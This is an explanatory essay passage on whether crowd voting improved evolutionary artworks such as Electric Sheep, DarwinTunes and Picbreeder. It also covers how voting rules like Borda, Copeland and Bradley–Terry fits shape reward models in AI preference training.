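Draves's conclusion is plausible, because the designers had a head start and votes were probably scarce in the early years. But even if the system was an amplifier, votes still mattered, because they helped determine which designers' sheep it amplified.

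### A preference for medium complexity

In *The Aesthetics and Fractal Dimension of Electric Sheep* (2008), Draves, Abraham and colleagues compared viewers' votes with fractal dimension, a measure of how densely a pattern fills space. A smooth line has a dimension of 1, a solid area has a dimension of 2, and wispy or crinkled shapes fall in between.

One standard way to measure this is to lay a grid over the picture and count the boxes that the pattern touches, then repeat the count with smaller boxes. If the number of boxes $N$ grows as the box width $\varepsilon$ shrinks according to

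$$N(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{-D}$$

then $D$ is the dimension. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the count for a line and quadruples it for a solid area. For a pattern of dimension 1.5, the count grows by a factor of $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$.

Sheep of intermediate fractal dimension did best in the voting, while very sparse and very dense ones did worse. In earlier experiments on still patterns, described in *Quantifying Aesthetic Preference for Chaotic Patterns*, Aks and Sprott also found that preferences varied with fractal dimension.

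The curve is good evidence that the votes weren't just noise, since random key presses should not favour any particular dimension. But it only describes which sheep people favoured, and it could look the same if the flock had never changed, so it doesn't show that voting improved the flock. A flock that moved towards the top of the curve over many generations would be evidence of improvement.

The curve also doesn't show that fractal dimension measures quality. Plenty of dull patterns must have a medium dimension, and viewers may have been responding to something that varies along with it, such as colour or speed. A vote records only that somebody liked a sheep enough to press a key. That is direct evidence if "better" means "more to the voters' liking", but any other meaning requires different evidence.

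Simpler statistics can also hide an inverted U. Suppose three sheep with dimensions of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 get 2, 8 and 2 votes. The ordinary correlation between dimension and votes is zero, because it measures only straight-line relationships.

### The Las Vegas Effect

Draves told Vice that because the screensaver depended on voting, it appealed to "the lowest common denominator". Sheep with very bright colours and fast motion got a lot of votes and filled the screensaver. He named this the "Las Vegas Effect" and called the winners "flashy-trashy".

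Scott Draves's remedy was to overrule the voters and choose sheep himself. He went through thousands, picked a few he found beautiful, and sent them back to the network to render at higher resolution. He edited the results into limited-edition works, and the sales helped pay for the servers. According to SIGGRAPH, he began doing this in 2005, picking from the archives as well as the living flock. *Dreams in High Fidelity* came in an edition of four, and each copy included a sheep that the others didn't have.

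Draves's complaint is one man's taste against that of thousands of viewers, and he had a commercial reason to sell something different from the free screensaver. But he did find what he wanted among the sheep. The crowd's votes may have been a poor guide to the ones he would like, yet the system still produced enough variety for him to choose from. (Some of that variety surely came from the designers, and some from older flocks in the archive.)

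### Polled paintings

Galanter argued against crowd voting on the grounds that polling leads to what is "unremarkable and mediocre". Draves had nearly the opposite complaint, objecting to sheep that were too flashy.

Galanter cites as evidence Komar and Melamid's polls, which asked people about their favourite colours, subjects and picture sizes. One of the resulting paintings, *America's Most Wanted* (1994), is a bluish lakeside landscape with George Washington and some deer. The painting is funny because the popular elements don't belong together.

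A poll of ingredients can easily produce a picture that nobody asked for:

| Person | Colour | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blue | Landscape | Small |
| Ben | Blue | Portrait | Large |
| Cleo | Red | Landscape | Large |
| Majority | Blue | Landscape | Large |

"Large", "blue" and "landscape" each get two votes out of three, but no one wanted a large blue landscape. People who vote on whole candidates, as in Electric Sheep and Galápagos, can reject a combination that doesn't work. Breeding combines features of two favourites without a vote, but the child then has to win votes. The polled paintings are therefore weak evidence against crowd-voted evolution.

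One reply to Draves and Galanter is that the crowd has different taste. If most viewers enjoy bright, fast sheep, a screensaver full of them is a success for most viewers. Draves partly conceded this when he said that the winners were "not necessarily" what he found beautiful.

Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, give a version of the mediocrity charge that this reply doesn't answer. They warn that users' preferences often conflict, and that a system that combines them may produce results that satisfy nobody. The standard here is the voters' own, so if most voters like the crowd's winner less than something they could have bred alone, it is mediocre even if no critic ever sees it. Secretan and colleagues give this risk as a reason for building Picbreeder differently but don't measure it. Researchers could do so by asking voters to compare the crowd's winner with what they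 bred alone.

### DarwinTunes

DarwinTunes comes closer to a proper test of whether public choice improves anything. Bob MacCallum, an expert on mosquito genetics at Imperial College London, built it with colleagues and published the results in 2012. The program kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of music, according to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012). It made the sounds from plain sine waves so that a listener's dislike of a particular instrument couldn't affect the ratings. The researchers fixed some of the musical structure in advance, giving every loop four bars of four beats and using the Western twelve-tone scale.

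Visitors rated loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". Each time 20 loops had been rated, the program discarded the bottom ten and paired the top ten at random. Each new loop combined its parents' code, with some random mutations. The program then discarded the parents too, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, so even a very popular loop survived only through its descendants.

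By the time of the paper, 6,931 listeners had made 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations, and the program had created 50,480 loops. That is about 12 ratings per listener but only 1.7 per loop, so whether a loop reached the top ten must often have depended on who happened to hear it. But random errors like these favour no particular kind of music, so they should slow improvement without pushing it in the wrong direction.

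The researchers then asked users to rate loops from different generations side by side, a test that would have been very useful for Electric Sheep. Ratings collected during the run could have risen because later visitors were more generous or because tastes had changed. Collecting ratings of old and new loops over the same period avoids both problems. The average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off.

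This is strong evidence that the ratings improved the music, at least for people who visit such a website, though MacCallum told Inside Science that "more pleasing is not the same as a Mahler symphony". Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, described the result as something like electronic dance music and suspected that the audience included "a whole lot of little ravers". The people who rated the old and new loops at the end also used the site, so they probably shared some of the tastes that had shaped the music.

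Sharon Levy, a teacher of music literature, pointed out two limits of DarwinTunes. Great composers arrange and transform their material over much longer stretches than eight seconds, and every DarwinTunes participant has the same small role, regardless of musical skill. Electric Sheep avoided the second limit by letting skilled designers add whole sheep of their own.

### Why the improvement stopped

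The music might have levelled off because it was already as good as the format allowed, but the researchers found evidence against this. They measured how clear the chords in each loop were and how complex its rhythm was. Both traits went with higher ratings, and both stopped rising at about the same time as the music's appeal. From the ratings, the researchers estimated which levels of the two traits would please listeners most, and the loops hadn't reached them. (The estimate covers only these two traits, so the loops could have been closer to a limit in other respects.)

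The likelier explanation, according to Scientific American, is that children had become too different from their parents. A simplified calculation shows how this can stop progress while listeners keep choosing as carefully as ever. Let $S$ be the parents' advantage over the average loop, $h$ the share of it that their children inherit, and $L$ the average damage from mutation and mixing. The change from one generation to the next is

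$$\Delta = hS - L$$

If loops average 3.0 and the chosen parents average 3.5, then $S = 0.5$. If children inherit half the advantage and lose 0.25 to damage, then $\Delta = 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.25 = 0$, and the next generation is no better than the last.

Damage of this kind probably grows as the music improves. A random change is more likely to spoil a melody that fits its rhythm than a loop that is close to noise. Mixing two good loops can also separate parts that worked well only together. According to a summary by the BEACON Center, an evolution research centre, Chris Adami argued in a commentary on the study that clear chords and complex rhythms tended to occur together, and that sexual recombination was probably separating them.

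More votes would have done little to fix this. Leroi wanted to adjust the mutation and recombination rates instead. Electric Sheep's design suggests it may well have had a similar problem, since its server also spliced the codes of two parents.

In their letter *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) accept that ratings drove the improvement in DarwinTunes but question what it shows about real culture. The program changed the loops at random, whereas people who pass on a song or a story reshape it to suit themselves. They cite experiments in which artificial languages acquired basic properties of real language as they passed from learner to learner, although nobody selected the better ones.

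Electric Sheep was somewhere between DarwinTunes and that kind of culture, because the server mutated sheep at random but designers altered them on purpose. If deliberate changes matter as much as Claidière and colleagues think, a few designers could easily have contributed more than thousands of votes, which is roughly what Draves concluded.

### Votes against coin flips

Evolving populations change even when nobody makes meaningful choices, because some lines die out by chance. Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *µTunes*, controlled for this by breeding two populations of 100 melodies from the same starting point. In one, website visitors heard two melodies and chose the one they preferred. In the other, a simulated coin flip replaced each visitor's choice. The highest-ranked fifth of the melodies bred, and their offspring replaced the lowest-ranked fifth.

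After about 7,000 comparisons and 45 generations, the voters' melodies had become simpler than the coin-flip melodies. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is lower when a melody uses fewer different intervals (steps between notes) or uses some much more often than others. The voters' melodies also used more consonant intervals and changed direction less often, but their rhythms became more varied.

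DarwinTunes listeners had also favoured clear chords and complex rhythms. The agreement between two separate audiences makes it more likely that the votes reflected a real preference, at least among people used to Western music. The preference for complex rhythms also suggests that crowds don't always choose the simplest option.

The coin flips make a good control, but Sidorov and colleagues describe only one control population, so some of the differences could be luck. They also didn't have anyone rate early melodies against late ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence than DarwinTunes that votes changed the music, but it doesn't show that the changes were improvements.

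### Picbreeder and branching

Picbreeder, which opened in August 2007, had no shared vote. Each user bred pictures alone and published the results. Anyone else could branch from a published picture by breeding from a copy, while the original stayed on the site. One user could turn a face into a butterfly while another made the same face more lifelike.

Users rated each other's pictures, and the front page displayed those with high ratings, but the site didn't delete those with low ratings. The page also showed eight random pictures each time it loaded, so that unpopular ones had some chance of being noticed.

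By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 pictures, and 88% of them had branched from another picture. A published picture had about 20 generations of breeding in its final session but 151 in its whole ancestry, spread over about ten earlier sessions. A single user usually stops after 10 to 20 generations.

Longer ancestry did not make pictures more popular, though. Secretan and colleagues point out that 98% of the top-rated pictures took more than 20 generations, and argue that a single user would have been unlikely to reach them. But top-rated pictures averaged 154 generations, almost the same as the average for all pictures. The correlation between a picture's rating and its number of generations was only 0.088. (A curve like the one for fractal dimension could be hiding behind that number, but the nearly equal averages also suggest that the number of generations made little difference.)

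Popularity was not much use for choosing parents either. Top-rated pictures averaged 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for pictures in general. Secretan and colleagues take this as a reason to promote promising pictures. However, about four times as many people branched from a top-rated picture (1.09 against 0.27), which is about the same ratio as for top-rated children. Top-rated pictures may have produced more top-rated children simply because more people worked from them.

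Most top-rated pictures did not have a top-rated parent. The 763 top-rated pictures averaged 0.37 top-rated children each, which accounts for only about 280 of the 763. If Picbreeder had allowed breeding only from its top-rated pictures, it might never have produced the other 480 or so. Electric Sheep took a similar risk whenever it deleted an unpopular sheep.

Like Electric Sheep, Picbreeder relied heavily on a few people. The ten most prolific users, about 2% of those registered, published over half of the top-rated pictures. One user published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the site's total, while most visitors only looked. Each picture received an average of only 1.4 ratings.

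### Losing the stepping stones

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested what happens when a picture that people found by following their interests becomes a fixed goal. They took six Picbreeder pictures and tried to evolve each one again with the same algorithm, but with a computer instead of a person judging the candidates. The computer scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

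| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

A full run tried about 4.5 million candidates (150 in each generation), while the original line leading to the skull took about 1,100. The runs failed because the useful intermediate pictures don't look like the target. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Picbreeder users had kept them because they were interesting in themselves, but a program that selects for resemblance to a skull would discard them.

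The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computer because Woolley and Stanley chose targets that people had already found. Picbreeder's users would almost certainly not find the same skull if they started again. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge this, but argue that an evolutionary system should be judged by how many interesting things it finds, not by whether it can find one of them again.

The experiment also doesn't show that voting fails, because people who vote for whatever they like at the moment aren't steering towards a fixed picture. But a system that deletes the pictures that lose the vote will keep a dish-shaped one only if enough people like it at the time, whereas on Picbreeder just one person had to publish it.

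### Votes, quality and diversity

A claim that voting "improved" an artwork could mean that later candidates got more votes, that independent judges rated them higher, or that there was more variety to choose from. One of these can increase while another decreases.

A rise in votes is the easiest sign of improvement to record, but it is also the hardest to interpret because it could come from a friendlier audience or from designers who have learned what catches the eye. When people train an AI model on votes, its score can likewise keep rising after its answers have stopped improving.

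Diversity can fall even while every kind of candidate survives. Imagine a flock of thirty sheep in ten families of three. After some voting, one family has 21 sheep and the other nine have one each. There are still ten families, but a viewer will mostly see one. A common measure of this is the effective number of families,

$$\frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_k^2}$$

where $p_i$ is each family's share of the flock. It falls from 10 to 2. The average vote may well have gone up, because most viewers like the large family, but anyone who preferred the other nine is worse off.

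Picbreeder has the best evidence of lasting variety. Its ten most common tags, which included "Face", "Alien" and "Cool Pattern", covered only 14% of the published pictures, although users may have used different tags for the same thing. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the site had almost 10,000 pictures after seven years. In µTunes, the voters' melodies split into several distinct clusters, which Sidorov and colleagues tentatively compare to new species. They don't report whether the coin-flip melodies also split, so voting may not have caused the split.

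Testing whether voting improved quality requires judges who took no part in the voting and don't know which candidates are old or new. DarwinTunes came closest, but its judges were users of the same site. Researchers could still run a better test on Electric Sheep, because Draves kept the genetic codes. They could render early and late sheep from one of the year-long flocks at the same resolution and show each equally often to new viewers. Scoring hand-designed and bred sheep separately would show how much of any improvement came from the designers.

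## What does a combined vote measure?

Anyone who ran that test on Electric Sheep would still have to choose a rule for combining the new viewers' votes. A combined vote measures people's preferences together with the rule used to combine them. The rule hardly matters when people mostly agree, but if they disagree, different rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

Suppose ten people watch three animations. Six like A best, then C, then B. The other four like C best, then B, then A.

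A wins on first choices, by six votes to four. It also wins by majority, because the same six people prefer it to both B and C. The Borda count gives a candidate 2 points for each first-place ranking, 1 for each second and 0 for each last, so C wins with 14 points, ahead of A with 12 and B with 4. In approval voting, people name every candidate they find acceptable. If the six accept A and C and the four accept B and C, C wins again, with the approval of all ten.

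Both artworks could keep more than one winner. If each person in Galápagos stood in front of a single favourite, A and C would both survive. If Electric Sheep picked parents by a simple lottery and each person voted only for a favourite, A would have a 60% chance of becoming a parent and C a 40% chance.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 6 | 0 | 4 | A wins |
| Head-to-head contests won | 2 | 0 | 1 | A wins |
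| Borda points | 12 | 4 | 14 | C wins |
| Approvals | 6 | 4 | 10 | C wins |
| Galápagos | Chosen | Not chosen | Chosen | A and C survive |
| Lottery | 60% | 0% | 40% | A or C breeds |

Most people like animation A best, but C is the one that nobody minds. A seems the fairer winner of a prize, but C is probably the better choice for a screen that all ten people have to share.

B changes the Borda winner even though no voter ranks it first. Without B, A would beat C by 6 points to 4. Adding B gives A one more point from each of six voters and C one more from each of the ten, so C wins by 14 points to 12. The winner can therefore depend on which other animations are in the flock.

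The arrow keys in Electric Sheep raise the same problem. If all ten viewers pressed the up arrow for their favourite and the down arrow for their least favourite, and the server subtracted down votes from up votes, C would finish on +4, A on +2 and B on −6, which are their Borda scores minus ten. If the server counted only up votes, A would win. Since we don't know which method the server used, we can't tell whether it rewarded favourites like A or compromises like C. The same voters could produce either the mediocrity Galanter expected from polls or the flashiness Draves complained of, depending on how their votes were counted.

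### The Bradley–Terry model

Companies that train models on human preferences don't usually set out to hold a Borda count. They fit a reward model to people's choices, typically with the Bradley–Terry model that Christiano and colleagues used. It gives every candidate $i$ a score $r_i$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\exp(r_i) + \exp(r_j)}$$

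Two candidates with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 raises the chance of winning to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set B's score to 0.

Suppose a company asks each of the ten voters to compare all three pairs. A wins 12 of its 20 comparisons, C wins 14 and B wins 4. These win counts are the same as the Borda points, because a candidate gets one Borda point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it.

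The company then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. At the best fit, each candidate's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so for A

$$10 \, P(\text{A beats C}) + 10 \, P(\text{A beats B}) = 12$$

A candidate with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any opponent, so the scores must rank the candidates in the same order as their total wins. Solving the equations gives scores of about 1.55 for C, about 1.24 for A and 0 for B.

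| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 40% | 58% |
| A against B | 60% | 78% |
| C against B | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks C first even though a majority prefers A to C. More data would not change this ranking, because ten million voters split in the same proportions would produce the same scores.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. If people compare evenly sampled pairs, and the model can give each candidate any score, the scores rank the candidates by Borda count. The mathematics predates RLHF, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from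 preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

Two seemingly technical choices can change the winner. One is how often each pair appears. In the ten-voter example, A moves ahead of C if the company shows the A–C pair more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) raises this concern about Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Its leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry fit, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

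The other is whether the company trains on individual votes or on majority verdicts. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's answer. For the ten voters, that leaves A over C, A over B and C over B, so A comes first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. A developer who keeps only majority verdicts to clean up noisy labels is therefore also changing the voting rule.

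### Hidden disagreement

A 60–40 split between A and C could mean that ten people all slightly prefer A and choose inconsistently, or that six people always prefer A and four always prefer C. The Bradley–Terry model treats every split as the first kind, because it gives each option one score for all voters and attributes disagreement to chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is unavailable to the reward model, such as who is choosing. They imagine a company training a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly, but poorer students may never hear about money they need.

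They also trained reward models on a real dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, compared with 25% for a model trained on the mixture. Another version gave each answer a range of possible scores, with a wide range indicating disagreement. When they compared answers by the bottom of the range, the rate fell to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

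Asking the same people again would help separate inconsistency from real disagreement. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent crowd from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which kinds of voter there are and how common each kind is, but this requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

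### Should training meet the standards of voting theory?

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should openly choose the rule they use to combine people's preferences. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, have compared such rules for decades. In one of the paper's proposals, several people rank the answers to a question, and developers combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule and train the reward model on the result.

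Choosing a voting rule is difficult even when the choice is made openly. In an example with 23 voters and three candidates, Conitzer and colleagues apply three respected rules and get three different winners. They also cite a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose a rule works for any set of rankings, always produces a consistent order, ranks one candidate above another whenever every voter does, and ranks two candidates without regard to any third. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, such a rule must copy one voter's ranking. Any acceptable rule therefore fails at least one of these conditions, and most let a candidate like B affect the contest between A and C.

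Breeding produces many near-copies, which cause a related problem. Suppose A has a child, A2, that looks almost the same. Three of A's six supporters slightly prefer A2, and the four other voters put A2 last, just below A. C now wins on first choices, with 4 votes against 3 each for A and A2. With four candidates, the Borda count awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and A wins with 19 points to C's 18. Adding one animation that hardly differs from its parent has changed the winner under both methods. In the lottery, A and A2 together still have 60% of the tickets.

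Language models produce near-copies too, since they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It works in theory, but somebody has to decide how to measure closeness.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test preference training against two basic standards. If everybody prefers one candidate to another, the final ranking should place that candidate higher. If majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the final ranking should match it. For the ten voters, the first standard requires C to rank above B, and the second requires A, then C, then B. The Bradley–Terry scores above meet only the first standard.

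Real reward models can fail even the first standard. They calculate scores from features that many answers share, so they can't score each answer independently. For example, a model might score sheep only by brightness and symmetry, with most of the comparisons involving large differences in brightness. Its weights would mainly fit those comparisons, so it may incorrectly rank a pair in which everyone prefers the sheep that is slightly dimmer and more symmetrical. Ge and colleagues proved that such failures can occur when the score is a weighted sum of features, and designed another rule, based on Copeland's, that meets both standards.

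Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the problem persists when the reward model is a more complicated formula or a small neural network of any fixed width. For weighted sums, they could guarantee agreement with unanimous voters only in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions of difference equally. Balancing the training data may therefore help more than making the reward model more flexible.

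These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that thousands of raters rarely agree completely. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. One answer could then be worse than another on every principle and still get the higher reward.

Ge and colleagues' strongest argument is that fitting one set of scores to votes makes sense when people are giving noisy estimates of the same truth, such as which of two summaries is more accurate, but much less sense when they want different things. People voting on animations clearly want different things.

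### How much satisfaction can a vote lose?

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the six voters in the larger group would enjoy A at 10 out of 10, C at 9 and B at 0, while the other four would enjoy C at 10, B at 5 and A at 0. C then averages 9.4 and A averages 6. But if the six would enjoy C at only 1, its average falls to 4.6 and A becomes the better choice, even though all ten rankings are the same in both cases.

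Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average that a method achieves. Choosing A in the first case above gives a ratio of $9.4 / 6 \approx 1.57$, so average satisfaction could have been 57% higher.

Some inconsistency in people's choices helps the votes identify the better animation, because people who barely care choose almost at random. Gölz and colleagues put satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, in which $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the option they prefer. At $\beta = 5$, someone choosing between options they rate 1 and 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time. With that value, A would win only 38% of its comparisons with C in the first case, because its six supporters barely prefer it. In the second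 case it would win 60%, so the votes would favor the better animation in both cases.

This works only up to a point, because once people choose almost perfectly, a stronger preference barely changes their votes. Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. The Borda count can do worse, though never worse than the square of this number. For RLHF with the usual limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the worst case can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

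Nash learning from human feedback is the method that reaches the limit. It uses no scores and trains a model whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any rival's answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that this goal leads to an older voting rule, the maximal lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of selection. A candidate that beats every other head to head gets 100%, so A would win outright among the ten voters.

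In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, no candidate beats both of the others. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The maximal lottery selects B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, even though C wins the Borda count.

Nash learning's worst-case guarantee gives developers a good reason to consider it when they know little about how strongly voters feel, though other methods may work better for some groups.

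### Keeping more than one winner

A maximal lottery still lets a bare majority decide the outcome. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, Nash learning always gives that answer, and so does RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this ignores almost half the people and that a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the result. They want each answer to appear roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best.

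The Electric Sheep lottery would do this if each viewer voted once, for a favourite. Paired comparisons often don't contain enough information to work out what share of voters favours each option. Suppose half of the voters rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, yet half the voters favour A in the first case and B in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose a mixture close to them.

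Other researchers use several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of them so that the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds a personal reward model for each annotator from a few shared components, then forms a jury from these models.

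A model can also give different people different answers, much as Picbreeder let users follow separate branches. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, even when those groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. The new method reduced this to 1.08, so that group lost much less. The test was small, and the method helps only if the system knows something about its users related to their tastes.

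If the company could tell which of the ten voters belonged to each camp, it could show A to six people and C to four, and everyone would get their favourite. Galápagos could not have done this, because all its visitors saw the same twelve screens.

### The case for one pooled score

A single score is simple to train on, and pooling votes reduces noise. If everyone shares the same taste but each vote is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Dividing the voters into groups loses some of this benefit. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of membership, and most would have very few votes.

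Personal reward models can also make a system worse at things everybody needs. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences and found declines of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. The experiments used a small model from 2023, so the size of the declines may differ in current systems. The benefit of personalization may also be small. In one of the study's datasets, which contained five people's ratings of summaries, the majority's choice matched each person's own choice 81% to 87% of the time.

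Some products have to behave the same way for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a national government that wants a single system for all its citizens, and add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another. Proportional mixtures are a particularly bad idea for safety. A chatbot should not give dangerous answers 4% of the time because 4% of voters like them. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers should first set a minimum standard that no preferences can override, even though this rules out many things people want.

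These are good reasons to build one model, but they don't justify discarding the record of who voted for what. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds that the best target for a single model is the average reward across types of user, and that learning this average requires extra information about the annotators. Anonymous comparisons generally produce something closer to a Borda count.

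Partial pooling is a compromise between one score for everybody and a separate score for each person. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to raters who use a scale from 0 to 100 in different ways, because a fully pooled model describes an average rater who may match no real one. (The ten voters have the same problem: the model predicts that C beats A 58% of the time, while six people never choose C over A and four always do.) In a simple version of the method, the estimate for a person with $n$ ratings is

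$$\frac{n}{n + k} \times \text{own average} + \frac{k}{n + k} \times \text{group average}$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the group counts. With $k = 20$, a newcomer with 5 ratings gets an estimate that is 80% the group's, while for someone with 180 ratings it is 90% their own.

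## Can such votes be used as training data for a model?

Votes like those in Galápagos and Electric Sheep could train a model to predict which images people will like, provided someone records the circumstances of each vote as well as its result. Neither Sims nor Draves describes keeping such a record, and there seems to be no published model trained on votes from either artwork.

### What to record

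Vote totals alone are poor training data. A useful record has six parts:

1. The candidate, in enough detail to reproduce what the voter saw.
2. The alternatives on show, because picking a creature from among eleven dull ones says less for it than picking it from among eleven good ones.
3. The candidate's exposure, including the times when it appeared and nobody voted.
4. The voter. A random code number is enough to connect one person's votes without revealing a name.
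5. The time of the vote.
6. The question that the voter was answering.

The two artworks have different gaps.

| Part of the record | Galápagos | Electric Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Equations, at least for recent generations | Genetic codes in a server database |
| Alternatives | Twelve creatures side by side | None side by side |
| Exposure | Roughly equal within each round | Play counts on users' computers from 2008 |
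| Voter | No way to tell visitors apart | A code for each installation by 2005, perhaps not attached to votes |
| Time | No known log | Dates for sheep, but perhaps not for votes |
| Question | Printed instructions | Up or down |

Galápagos may have stored a record of its visitors' choices. Its computers must have kept past generations for at least a while for the "Previous" sensor to work. Since only chosen creatures survived a round, an archive of the generations in order would have shown which creatures were chosen and which were rejected, even without a sensor log. But no such archive is known, and it wouldn't have shown who stepped on the sensors.

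The DeCordova Museum's instructions also changed the criterion slightly between rounds, from the most intriguing or satisfying creature in the first round to one "that you prefer" in later rounds. An ugly, baffling creature could easily be the most intriguing one on show even if nobody preferred it. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice would predict some mixture of the two.

Electric Sheep got better at telling its users apart. In 2003 Draves made no attempt to identify them, but by June 2005 each installation generated a unique ID, according to the software's change log, copied on Ecosyste.ms. User accounts followed in 2008. That August, to protect privacy, the developers also stopped the software from sending the user's computer account name as a default nickname. If the server stored installation IDs with votes, it could have linked the votes from one machine without that name,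 but the change log doesn't show whether it did.

Two people voting on the same sheep may not have seen the same thing. The iPad app let viewers choose which sheep to watch and, according to Devenot, change the speed or freeze the animation. The record of each vote should therefore include the speed, resolution and type of device as well as the sheep's genetic code.

### Exposure

Suppose one sheep appears 1,000 times and gets 50 up votes, while another appears 100 times and gets 10. The sheep with more displays has five times as many votes but half the approval rate:

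$$\frac{50}{1000} = 5\% \qquad \frac{10}{100} = 10\%$$

In a lottery based on vote totals, the less popular sheep would be five times as likely to breed. A reward model trained to predict totals would also score it higher, and might mostly learn which sheep the server shows often.

The approval rates are themselves uncertain. If every display is an independent chance of a vote, the usual 95% ranges are about 3.8% to 6.5% for the sheep with 1,000 displays and 5.5% to 17.4% for the other. The second sheep is probably better, but more displays would help. (The displays surely weren't independent, since one person could see the same sheep many times.)

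Electric Sheep almost certainly showed some sheep more often than others. Draves explains that the screensaver moves between sheep by following the transitions that connect them. A sheep with four transitions leading to it will therefore tend to appear more often than a sheep with one, whatever viewers think of either. Popular sheep also lived longer, so they were displayed more and had more chances to collect votes.

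Small changes to the software affected exposure too. In December 2002 the Linux version began downloading older sheep before newer ones, reversing its previous order. In June 2008 it began deleting its most-played sheep to make room for new ones, and in November it began counting plays instead of estimating them by simulation. A later version added an option to play sheep more evenly. These changes were probably meant to give viewers more variety, but a researcher would also need play counts to calculate approval rates.

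However, the play counts apparently stayed on people's computers. Electric Sheep's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the software sends the server only the frames it has drawn and any votes the user casts. Without a count of the plays that drew no vote, the server can't calculate an approval rate. Download figures would be a poor substitute, because a computer might play a downloaded sheep once or five hundred times.

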